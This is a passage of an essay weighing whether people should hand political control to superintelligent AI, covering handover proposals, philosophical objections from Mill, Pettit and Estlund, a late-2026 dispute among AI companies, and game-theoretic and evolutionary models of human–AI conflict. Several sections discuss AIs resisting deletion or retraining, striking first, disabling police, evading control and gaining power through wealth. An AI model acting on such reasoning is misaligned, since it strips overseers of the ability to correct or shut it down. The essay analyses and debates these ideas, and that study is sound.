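In *President Claude*, Alexander imagines that a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for office. The candidates in 2028 are JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a perfectly aligned Claude 10, a future version of Anthropic's AI model. Claude is cleverer than the others and agrees with you more than they do. It cannot lie, and it knows when to ask for advice. Alexander asks whether you would vote for it, and complains that people prefer to look for a hidden flaw. One could vote for Claude without giving up self-government, because a president faces Congress, the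 courts and another election. Alexander considers this a stronger arrangement than Kemalist AI, but voters can remove a president more easily than they can remove an army.

The *Parliament of Angels* gives each citizen an AI representative. She trains it by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire or naming a favourite pundit and the points on which they disagree. It then votes as she would if she were cleverer, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's AIs, though she can overrule it. These representatives would help with a problem Alexander sees in California, where interest groups hide favours for themselves in ballot measures that few voters have time to study. But the more the AI improves on a citizen's opinions, the less clearly it represents her. It might conclude, for example, that she would oppose the death penalty if she were better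 informed, even though she has supported it all her life.

Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI* lists the fourth arrangement as *Night Watchman*. Political philosophers use this name for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. An AI of this kind would presumably stop people from seizing power or building terrible weapons, and leave them to run everything else. It would need overwhelming force, so people would have to trust it almost completely even though they would still make most decisions themselves.

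In the last arrangement, called *God*, people who are satisfied that a godlike AI is fully aligned ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit." The biotech writer Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, takes this to be the version Alexander favours and asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Even if they could, the request would let the AI decide what is good for people as well as how to provide it. The AI might choose to give the power back, but it would no longer be obliged to.

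Teslo says the scenario *AI 2040* gives the most concrete account of handover. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes what appears to be the same scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project offer as a wish list, not a forecast. In it, the United States realises that it can't control AI while racing China, so the two countries agree to regulate it jointly. America then makes only good choices until 2040, while other governments behave as they normally would and sometimes try to cheat.

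Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* describes a scenario it finds unconvincing, in which countries slow AI down under a threat of "mutual assured compute destruction." People end up with gods as servants and start spreading to nearby galaxies within two decades. This could be a handover even if the AIs really are servants, because a servant who is much wiser than its master can end up making all the decisions, as the superintelligence did with the committee that stopped reading.

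### AIs that revise their values

Alexander wants AIs to serve the interests people have. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants them to follow moral arguments even to conclusions most people now reject. Designers could give AIs more compassion than evolution gave us, a superintelligence would better understand the consequences of its decisions, and some dangers may develop too quickly for people to respond.

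Before handing most decisions to AIs, Bentham's Bulldog would want strong evidence that they weren't scheming. The AIs would also need to be good at philosophy, have coherent preferences, be willing to keep revising their values and be far more intelligent than people. They would first need to have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company.

The case for revising values rests on how much value a moral mistake could lose. *Totalism* holds that a population with more total wellbeing is better. A *critical-level* theory counts an extra life as good only if it is happy enough. If totalism is true, and a vast number of barely happy lives is the most efficient way to produce wellbeing, then a world designed to be best on a critical-level theory might achieve 1 per cent of the possible value. If the critical-level theory is true, the totalist's ideal world might be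 worse than nothing. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would act on the right answer even if AIs told them.

If there are no moral truths, the AIs would look for a compromise. Suppose that after careful thought, half of humanity would become totalists, 30 per cent would accept the person-affecting view and 20 per cent would accept a critical-level theory. The AIs would then decide as a parliament split in those proportions would.

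Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than 10 per cent of the value of the best one, and that the unguided world that human control would probably produce has less than 10 per cent of the value of the compromise. If the best world is worth 100, human rule is then worth less than 1. A handover to AI that would produce either the best world or nothing of value would be worth the gamble at a 1 per cent chance of success. If failure were worth −10, because the AIs might do terrible things, the chance would need to be about 10 per cent. Someone who valued a pleasant human-run future at 60 would want a chance above 60 per cent even if failure were worth 0, so the argument depends mostly on the guess about human rule.

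The conditions are also hard to test together. People can examine an AI's current values, but these AIs are supposed to change theirs. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs do philosophy better than the best humans. The philosophers could recognise skilful arguments, but they have not agreed on the answers, and their disagreement is a main reason for the handover. Nobody can check a theory of population ethics the way anyone can check that a chess program wins.

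Reflective AIs might also accept Shiller's argument for replacing us. Bentham's Bulldog says that when what we want conflicts with what is objectively valuable, we should choose the latter. So this plan serves human interests only if moral reasoning turns out to favour them, and otherwise it is closer to successionism. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which current values govern the space near Earth, while AIs use distant space to produce as much value as possible. This would protect people only if the AIs kept the deal after concluding that it wasted resources.

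Bentham's Bulldog replies to the complaint that people would lose their say by arguing that voters already hand power to representatives, and that each generation eventually hands it to the next. But voters can dismiss representatives, who also have to live under the laws they pass. Each generation also gets a turn at governing before it hands over power, whereas no human would get another turn under a permanent AI government.

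### What a good master takes away

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill rejected the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He argued that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good, and that people who had no part in public decisions would become passive, with little reason to inform themselves or to care about anything beyond their private lives. A despot could allow free debate, but then a public opinion would form that he didn't control. He would have to give way to it and stop being a despot, suppress it, or govern against constant opposition.

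A superintelligence might see almost everything, so Mill's argument has to rest on how being governed by it would affect people's characters. A benevolent AI that cared about their characters could let towns run their own schools and police. The responsibility would have to be real, because people don't learn to govern by making decisions that an AI quietly corrects. Mill's argument counts heavily against the godlike AI and much less against the Night Watchman. It also counts against present-day democracies in which most people vote every few years and take no other part in governing.

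Mill's record shows a danger in his reasoning. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in *On Liberty* he accepted despotic rule over people he called barbarians, provided it improved them. A superintelligence could regard us as he regarded Indians. Colonial rulers were poor judges of who was fit to govern, and that is a good reason to distrust anyone who makes such a judgement. The reason is weaker if we assume that the ruler really is wise and kind.

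The philosopher Philip Pettit objects even to a ruler who leaves people's characters unharmed. In the republican tradition that he defends in *Republicanism* (1997), freedom is the absence of *domination*. You are dominated if another party can interfere with you at will, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. Pettit's other example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her doting husband allows her nearly everything except macaroons, but she isn't free, because the law lets him withdraw his permission.

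A defender of handover could reply that a perfectly aligned AI can't change its mind in that way, since it would never want to interfere wrongly. Pettit would ask for a restraint that doesn't depend on the ruler's character, such as a law that the slave or wife can enforce. People who keep every decision for themselves may not meet this demand either, because if their AI tools could overpower them, they still have to trust in the tools' goodwill. Republicans therefore have a reason to object to a superintelligence that people can't restrain, whatever its role.

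We already live with such dangers, since an army could always turn on everyone else. But soldiers are separate people, and it is hard for them to conspire without somebody refusing or talking. AI agents may find it much easier, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this entitles them to govern: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know what you should eat, but she has no authority to order you to eat it. Estlund thinks that political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will disagree about who knows best.

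People might disagree less about an AI's expertise than about a human's. If an AI had correctly predicted the effects of every tax and treaty for fifty years, it would be unreasonable to deny its skill at prediction. Its moral wisdom would be easier to doubt, because a Catholic and a utilitarian would judge its answers differently. Estlund's argument could therefore allow AIs a large say in how to achieve political aims, while people still chose the aims.

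The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held a rival view. He thought, roughly, that someone has authority over you if following them makes you better at doing what you have reason to do than relying on your own judgement would. This resembles Alexander's idea of the state as a service, and it could give Claude 10 authority on many subjects. But Raz also thought that on some questions, deciding for yourself matters more than deciding well. The service argument fails if governing is one of those questions.

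People could also keep their authority and take the AI's advice. Suppose an AI would decide 95 per cent of questions well, people alone would decide 60 per cent well, and people follow the AI's advice 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it is right. People with advice would then decide 88 per cent of questions well (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60). Handing over authority would improve on that by 7 percentage points, compared with 35 if people had been governing without advice. The gain would be smaller if people mostly rejected bad advice, and larger if they ignored good advice on the biggest questions or took too long to act on it. If they always followed the advice, a handover would add nothing, but they might then be approving decisions without reading them.

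Juries are an example of how humans could take advice from AI while keeping the authority to decide. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz responds to a discussion of replacing jurors with AI. He argues that judges are already more accurate than juries, and that juries exist to check the legal system and protect people's rights. He would let human jurors question AIs and overrule them, but only deliberately. He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who warns that powerful people will press AI companies to slant their AIs. A human jury also protects the accused against this.

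### Inheritance and consent

Dean Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures but writes his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in a personal capacity. In an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture in October 2026, he describes a "silent consensus" among people who build AI or think about its future. Not all of them want AIs to run the world, but they think it is inevitable or can't picture an alternative. Ball believes it could happen through many sensible decisions, as in gradual disempowerment. He admits that no human "we" controls the world today, but says humans are collectively its main actor and wants them to remain so.

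Ball bases his case on humanity's past. Human beings came up out of the mud, built societies, discovered law and morality, and wrote down their history. He sees the living as stewards of that inheritance, with a duty to take part in it. He grants that AIs are in some sense heirs too, since they have read nearly all of the written record. His case doesn't depend on AI being a mere tool without real understanding, a view he considers a form of denial.

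This is close to Cohen's case for keeping what already exists, and it explains why people might feel that giving up control betrays their ancestors. But an heir can appoint a manager without giving away the estate. The argument may also weaken with time. If AIs made nearly every discovery and wrote nearly every important book for the next five hundred years, they could claim much of civilisation as their own.

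Ball also has an argument that doesn't depend on history. He doesn't lose his standing as a citizen when his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why he should lose it when a machine does. This is Estlund's point, and it applies to people whatever their ancestors built. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, offers a religious reason. According to NDTV Profit, he cites the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humanity dominion over the Earth. For a believer, an AI would not gain that dominion by being more competent.

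Teslo writes that someone who builds AI at a large company told her he didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no other option and feared human extinction more. To her, this promised utopia looks more like a dystopia. She objects that most of humanity never agreed to it, finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under it, and asks how people would still be useful to one another.

Her objection about consent applies even if AI rule would be excellent. A few thousand engineers have no right to choose it for eight billion people, just as a surgeon has no right to operate on a competent adult who refuses. Her account of who holds these views is weaker evidence, because it is an impression from conversations and not a survey. *AI* reports that she estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies hold some version of handoverism, with a higher share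 among people in core roles at the companies.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that leading AI executives were pushing back against a view it described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to NDTV Profit, the critics had not named Anthropic in public. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

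The report is poor evidence of how many people at Anthropic hold the view. Mowshowitz thinks that "top AI executives" mostly reflects a claim that OpenAI, a rival, often spreads, and that "some decision-making power" describes what already happens whenever an AI writes code for him. A little evidence about a named person comes from *AI*, which says that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke of a "handoff" in a 2025 interview, but it lists him as expecting a handoff, not welcoming one.

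Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient Greece and Rome that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI, which he calls a terrible idea.

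Amodei separates governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. His views on automating tasks are mixed. Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision, and Amodei thinks some automation may need to slow down to protect jobs. He says other companies sell similar products and face the same problems, and he accuses some of their leaders of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political reasons. Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample was a 2023 slide about Anthropic's safety policy, which probably wasn't Amodei's own.

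The argument from legitimacy is strong against any company or government that installed an AI ruler on its own. It is weaker against Alexander's President Claude, who would take office through a constitutional amendment and an election. The objection to that arrangement has to rest on self-determination, and "never" may be too strong. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because Parliament kept postponing one during the war. Most people accept that, partly because Parliament was elected and the delay was temporary.

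Earlier in November, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future." On 30 November, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than let it take control of the future from people. It wants limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people could not understand it. It says society could relax these limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

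OpenAI proposes to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The company also says that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the effect of the limits depends heavily on where the thresholds are set. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that he had warned in September of two very bad outcomes: humans losing control of the future to AI, and power concentrating in one person or company.

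The heads of both companies publicly reject handover, as does Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. On 4 December Mowshowitz replied that none of them has a stable alternative. He says most AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted, but every other plan he has seen either involves something worse or would not last long. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI.

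Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep humans in control with the help of AI monitors. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. This works only if somebody caps the speed of AI progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know a good way to do that. Competition makes such caps hard to maintain. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argues that for decades the most successful organisations have been those that handed most of their operations to machines.

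If Mowshowitz is right, human control of a superintelligence would be hard to maintain, but it doesn't follow that people should welcome AI rule. Someone who values self-government highly could take his argument as a reason to stop short of superintelligence. Altman's limits would partly achieve this, provided every developer accepted them.

### Elected AIs and human masters

The philosophical objections don't all apply to the same arrangements. Mill asks whether people keep real responsibilities, Pettit asks whether they can check their ruler, and Estlund asks whether everyone could reasonably accept the ruler's authority. The table applies these questions to five cases.

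| Arrangement | Mill | Pettit | Estlund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI president elected for one term | No objection | No objection if courts and Congress can check it | Probably no objection |
| AI ruler elected once, for ever | Objects | Objects | Objects on behalf of later generations |
| AI ruler that voters can dismiss at any time | Depends on how involved they stay | No objection if dismissal works | Probably no objection |
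| AI soldiers guarding a human democracy | No objection | Objects unless something can check the soldiers | Depends on who chose them |
| Human dictator | Objects | Objects | Objects |

A vote answers Teslo's complaint about consent only for the people who vote in favour. If 60 per cent chose permanent AI rule, the other 40 per cent would lose their share in government against their will, and within a century almost nobody living under the AI would have voted on it. Ordinary laws bind minorities too, but they can try to win the next vote. Mill held that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give up all freedom. A country that voted for permanent AI rule would be doing something similar to its children.

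An AI that voters could dismiss would be much less like a master, because people would only have lent it their authority, as they do to a prime minister. Whether they could take that authority back in practice is a separate question, and even a reliable off switch might not be enough. Voters would also need to notice when the AI was governing badly, and someone would have to be able to govern in its place. If no human had drafted a budget for forty years, people might keep a bad AI for fear of chaos. To keep their right of dismissal useful, they would need to go on running some things themselves, which is roughly what Mill recommended for other reasons.

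The case for AI rule is strongest where a few humans already dominate everyone else. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2025* estimated that 72 per cent of the world's population lived in autocracies. If a benevolent AI replaced a dictator, the dictator's subjects would lose no self-government, because they had none. Pettit would still call the AI a master, but his theory gives the subjects no reason to prefer the dictator, and they would be better off under the AI.

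But an AI strong enough to remove a dictator could also hold elections. If it respected people's wish to govern themselves, it would presumably do so and then protect the new government from coups. Human tyranny is therefore a better argument for having AI protect elected governments than for having it rule. Tyranny would support the case for permanent AI rule only if people kept electing tyrants or if elections had become a sham, which Alexander fears AI-written propaganda could cause.

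### Polls on who should decide

Public opinion bears directly on the argument from consent, but pollsters rarely ask in a useful form whether people would consent to government by AI. One answer Americans could choose in the Future of Life Institute's survey was that superhuman AI should wait until somebody proves it safe and "controllable." People who chose this answer probably wouldn't want such an AI to govern them, but the question didn't cover government by AI.

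In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in eleven countries whether they supported cutting the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. About 51 per cent of Europeans and 75 per cent of people in China were in favour, while 60 per cent of Americans were against. These answers predate ChatGPT, and many may reflect a low opinion of politicians more than a high opinion of AI. They also concern only some of the seats in a parliament, and a voter who would give her representative's job to an AI might still not want it to command the army.

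## Sharing the world instead of winning it

People could share the world with AIs under a bargain that neither side has reason to break, instead of handing over control or keeping it all themselves. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law could create such a bargain by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious, since corporations have all of these rights and aren't thought to feel pain.

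### Why each side would strike first

The argument concerns AIs of moderate power, which could threaten humanity but would run a real risk in doing so. People can switch off a weaker AI, and a vastly stronger one has no need to bargain.

Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company gains by replacing it. The AI can't pursue its goals after deletion, so it has reason to resist. Since police and governments would help the company, it has reason to disable them too. Threats of punishment don't deter it, because it already expects to be deleted. People can foresee this, so they have reason to act first.

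The table shows Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, with humans first and AIs second. "Stable" marks a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

| What the sides do | No rights for AIs | Rights against the worst treatment | Rights to own, contract and sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are hostile | 1,000 / 1,000 (stable) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 (stable) |
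| Only humans are hostile | 5,000 / 0 | 3,500 / 1,500 (stable) | 5,000 / 0 |
| Only AIs are hostile | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 5,000 | 0 / 5,000 |
| Neither is hostile | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Over 5,000 / over 5,000 (stable) |

If AIs have no rights, they and humans are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AIs hold back, attacking gets humans a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the AIs attack, it gets humans 1,000 instead of nothing. The AIs face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back.

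Only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order assumes that a successful attack disables the other side for good and that attacking works better than defending. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500 to the attacker, peace would be stable without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games could describe the situation and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

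The obvious remedy, forbidding people to delete AIs or change their goals, would create only a fragile peace. People could still make the AIs work for them all day, so in the middle column human hostility means exploitation. AIs get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, so they obey. But the peace lasts only if AIs get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. Humans could also revoke the protection whenever it became burdensome. And if people stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs would gain by attacking, so kindness would be dangerous.

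### How trade changes the payoffs

A contract not to fight is useless, because the winner of a war would leave no court in which to sue. Courts can enforce smaller bargains, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have got by attacking at the start.

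Mutual attack remains stable, however. Game theorists call this kind of game a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the other to leave. How much trust peace requires depends on how valuable trade is. Let *V* be the total value of trade to each side, and *q* the chance that the other side attacks. Trading is worth (1 − *q*) · *V*, and attacking is worth 1,000*q* + 5,000 · (1 − *q*), so trading is better only if

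*q* < (*V* − 5,000)/(*V* − 4,000).

If *V* is 5,001, a 0.1 per cent chance of attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. The threshold rises to 50 per cent if *V* is 6,000 and to 83 per cent if it is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights while AIs are still weak. People would be giving up work they could have forced AIs to do, which would be good evidence that they meant to keep the bargain.

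Whether peace is better than attack also depends on how patient the parties are. Salib and Goldstein leave patience out of the model and say that including it would generally just mean more deals before peace is the better choice. But if each deal is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/*d*, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06 per cent. With one deal a week, a party that discounted the future by more than about 3 per cent a year would prefer to attack, though almost anyone would be patient enough if there were thousands of deals a day.

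A more serious problem is that an attacker in the model ends up with 5,000 however long it has traded. A real attacker would keep its earnings and could also seize its victim's savings. Suppose future trade is always worth 10,000 to each side, and each saves everything it earns. The gain from attacking is then 5,000 plus the victim's savings, which exceeds 10,000 after 1,667 deals, the same number that makes peace worthwhile in the original model. War would destroy some of the savings, and trade often grows as traders get richer, so attacking may never become the better choice. But for peace to last, future trade has to stay worth more than what an attacker could gain.

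### What humans could still sell

AIs might at first buy land, chips and power stations from people. Once people had sold those, they would have only their work left to offer. Humans may remain better at some jobs for a while, such as delicate manual work, but Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually overtake them at everything. After that the bargain depends on *comparative advantage*, which can make it worth hiring someone who is worse at the job than you. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to spend an hour on it.

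An AI can get more working hours by copying itself, but every copy needs chips and energy. Suppose an AI wants only to discover prime numbers. If chips are scarce, it may hire people to look after its servers, whom it could pay in medicines, so that it doesn't have to use chips to control repair robots. If energy is scarce, humans compete with it because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI would then do best to take the energy and let people starve.

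Comparative advantage shows that trading with people can be better for an AI than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they have. Suppose a woman's work is worth 10 units of energy a day to an AI, while the land that feeds her could produce 50 as a solar farm. The AI would gain more by evicting her than by hiring her, and it could perhaps do so just by outbidding her for the land, as in absolute disempowerment. Salib and Goldstein answer that a very capable AI might end the energy shortage by inventing fusion power. It might, but people also need land, water and metals, and a shortage of any of these could make people and AI rivals again.

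Peace also requires that nobody knows when trade will end. If both sides knew that human work would become worthless in 2040, each would have reason to attack just before then. Each would then have reason to attack before the other did, and so on back to the present.

### Who enforces the bargain

Courts could enforce contracts against both humans and AIs. They could also punish an AI that broke the law, since it would now have money and a future to lose. Salib and Goldstein would ban AIs from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight, and would require them to report how they used their computing power. Fines would depend on how much an offence helped an AI toward unstoppable power, because by the time the AI did visible harm, it might be too late to fine it.

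All this works only while the police are stronger than the AI. After that, peace depends on each side fearing what it would lose by fighting. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were losing, which would hurt AIs much more than people. But it could go off by accident, and an AI planning an attack would try to disable it first.

Humans might break the bargain too. Governments seldom tax foreign companies so heavily that trade becomes pointless, even though those companies can't vote. But as Salib and Goldstein mention, Portugal's Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, and foreign merchants became reluctant to trade there. The wider evidence on trade and peace is encouraging but mixed. A 1999 review found that studies linking trade with peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one, but Britain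 and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914.

Rights could also make a later war worse, because an AI might use its earnings to become too strong to resist. Salib and Goldstein think the rights are still worth granting, since without them war is practically certain. Suppose humans would win that war 40 per cent of the time. Suppose also that rights would give an even chance of lasting peace, but that humans would win only 10 per cent of the time if war still came. Rights would then raise humanity's chance of peace or victory from 40 to 55 per cent. But if the chance of war without rights were only 30 per cent, humanity's chance of peace or victory would already be 82 per cent, and rights would lower it. The case for rights therefore depends on the claim that war is the default, which follows from the payoffs Salib and Goldstein chose.

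### Copies, votes and property

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a general right to copy themselves, because digital minds could quickly outnumber people. They take no firm view on whether AIs should be able to vote, but they think the bargain probably doesn't require it, since foreigners can make binding contracts in countries where they can't vote.

Denying AIs the vote does not limit how much property they can own. Suppose AIs start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and theirs grows by 30 per cent a year while human wealth grows by 5 per cent. AIs would own half of everything after about 22 years and 90 per cent after about 32. This would happen without any theft, and humans would be richer overall. But owners of that much property could influence governments without voting, by choosing where to invest. The bargain would then have prevented open conflict but still led to the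 gradual disempowerment of humans.

People could limit how much AIs may own, or tax their wealth and share the proceeds. But every such limit reduces what AIs gain from peace, so a strict one could bring back the reason to attack. Enforcement is also complicated because an AI that owed a large fine could give its money to a copy of itself and go bankrupt. To prevent this, the law would have to treat copies as one owner, which is difficult once they have worked apart for years and want different things. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to decide where one AI ends and another begins.

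### A model of coevolution

Helping humans might also make some AIs more numerous than others. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated 18 November, Lo and Zhao (2026), financial economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, use a mathematical model to work out when this could happen. They do not report observations of how AIs have evolved.

The model divides AIs into lineages whose members share weights and infrastructure. In each training cycle, a member either gives up a fraction *c* of its resources to help humans or uses everything to multiply. Lo and Zhao call the helpful behaviour "aligned," though the term describes an AI's behaviour and not its goals. In a fraction *p* of cycles, a disaster such as a security failure or a power shortage hits the whole lineage. Humans then restore a helpful AI with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability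 1 − *s*. The ratio *a* is the lineage's ability to restore itself divided by the humans' ability to restore it.

If humans give no other rewards, and *s* is above one half, natural selection favours a lineage whose helpful share is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) · (1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. Helpfulness works like insurance: it costs something in every normal cycle and pays out after a disaster. Suppose disasters strike in 2 per cent of cycles, helping costs 5 per cent, and humans judge correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the AIs can't restore themselves at all, *f* is about 35 per cent. If they are a tenth as good at it as humans, *f* falls to 24 per cent. It reaches zero when they are about a third as good. If humans judge no better than a coin toss, selection favours no helpfulness at all.

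People may need more help than selection favours. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at the rate

γ + Λ · [*f* · β₊ − (1 − *f*) · β₋],

where γ is growth without AI, β₊ and β₋ are the good and harm that helpful and selfish AIs do, and Λ rises as AIs become more numerous relative to people. Suppose γ, β₊ and β₋ are all 1 per cent. With *f* at 35 per cent, AI subtracts 0.3 · Λ percentage points, so the population starts to shrink once Λ is above about 3.3. The AIs are still helping, and selection still favours the help they give. If Λ can rise without limit, people are safe at these values only when at least half of what AIs do is helpful.

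A decline in the human population can also reinforce itself, because a smaller population can restore fewer AIs, which gives AIs less reason to help people. But if AIs can't restore themselves, they decline along with the humans, and under the model's assumptions they never drive humanity to extinction.

Lo and Zhao also find that human vigilance may not last. Checking which AIs deserve restoration takes effort, and people who don't check get the same benefits as those who do. Punishment is also unreliable, because weak penalties don't stop selfish behaviour and very strong ones can make it advantageous to look helpful or to evade control.

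Property rights for AIs could help or harm in this model. If humans also pay AIs for help in normal times, and the payment is at least *c*/(2*s* − 1) of an AI's normal earnings, selection favours complete helpfulness however well AIs can restore themselves. In the example, 5.6 per cent is enough. But AIs that own property can buy their own backup servers and so depend less on people. If humans later had nothing left to pay with, helpfulness would disappear. The arguments from trade and evolution thus lead to the same worry, that people may have nothing to offer once AIs can do everything for themselves.

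The model leaves out a good deal, including war and any planning or alliances among AIs. Developers also choose what to train next, so the evolution of AI may look more like dog breeding than like natural selection. Breeders can keep a trait that would never survive in the wild, but only as long as they are there to select for it.

### What the stronger party would owe

AIs could become far stronger than people and still want to treat them well. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses a series of invented memoirs to imagine humans who serve ants, and asks what success would look like in terms of the ants' own concepts.

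In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, and they don't know what to do when the ants start dying. In the second, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed vast numbers of them and release them beside the ants' nests. The ants can't understand what an anteater farm is. Other memoirs describe humans who understand the fungus that is killing the ants but may only give advice, or may only do things the ants would recognise. They can lead a sick ant away from the nest but can't give it an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

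More freedom brings different problems. In one memoir, humans may do anything except alter the Ant Hill, which is sacred. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, who stay on Earth and never learn that other planets exist. In another, a council works out what the ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some of them away at nearly the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. The council's members disagree about this, and no ant can tell them who is right.

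Conitzer assumes that the humans should serve the ants and asks only what that would involve. Asking what the humans *owe* the ants raises the same difficulty. Leaving the ants in peace would let the fungus kill them. If the humans followed their own ideas of a good life, they could end up helping the ants in ways the ants would hate, but following the ants' ideas would rule out the drug.

A reasonable compromise treats the ants' goals and their methods differently. Ants act to keep themselves and their colonies alive, so the drug serves a goal they already have, even though they can't understand how it works. A vet reasons the same way when she operates on a dog. But nothing an ant does suggests it wants to travel near the speed of light. On this approach, a superintelligence could cure our diseases by methods we couldn't understand, but it shouldn't redesign our lives around wishes it thought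 we would have if we were cleverer.

People also have an advantage over ants because they can judge an offer without knowing the science behind it. A person who knows no biology can still understand "this will probably save your life, but you may lose your memory," and refuse. Contracts rely on this ability, because the weaker party has to say what it wants and turn down the rest. They work less well for benefits that party has never imagined, because it can't ask for a drug it doesn't know is possible.

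### What human victory could do to AIs

Humans are currently the stronger party, so the same question applies to how we treat AIs. If some AIs are moral patients, permanent human control could wrong them by causing them pain, deleting them, rewriting their goals, or making them work without pay. Unpaid work is roughly what happens in the middle column of the payoff table, where humans are safe because AIs find obedience slightly better than rebellion. A human victory of that kind could mean exploiting AIs for as long as civilisation lasts.

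These wrongs depend on different capacities. An AI that can suffer has a claim not to be tortured, even if it has no idea of itself or its future. A claim to run its own life probably requires it to be a person. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes three necessary conditions for personhood: acting on something like beliefs and goals, understanding that others have minds, and being self-aware, which includes being able to reflect on one's own aims and change them. Ward found the evidence on the language models of the time inconclusive. They did well on some tests of understanding other minds, but their performance varied with the wording of the questions. He knew of no test of whether a model could reflect on its own goals.

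Ward concludes that if AIs are persons, trying to control and align them may be "ethically untenable." This seems too strong as a general rule. We quarantine people with dangerous diseases and imprison violent people without denying that they are persons, though we owe them evidence that the restriction is needed, decent treatment and regular reviews of whether it still is. Shaping an AI's first goals is also different from rewriting the goals of one that already exists and objects. Parents may raise a child to be kind, but they may not drug their adult son until he agrees with them. So personhood wouldn't rule out controlling AIs, but it would be hard to reconcile with controlling all of them forever, regardless of what they do.

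Salib and Goldstein doubt that concern for AI welfare will achieve much by itself. People know that animals suffer, yet factory farming is legal and common. They suggest that rights to own property and make contracts might protect AIs better, because an AI could pursue what was good for it without anyone else having to work out what that was. Such rights would help only AIs that can bargain, so an AI that can suffer but can't plan would need the kind of protection that cruelty laws give to animals.

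### Gentleness towards something dangerous

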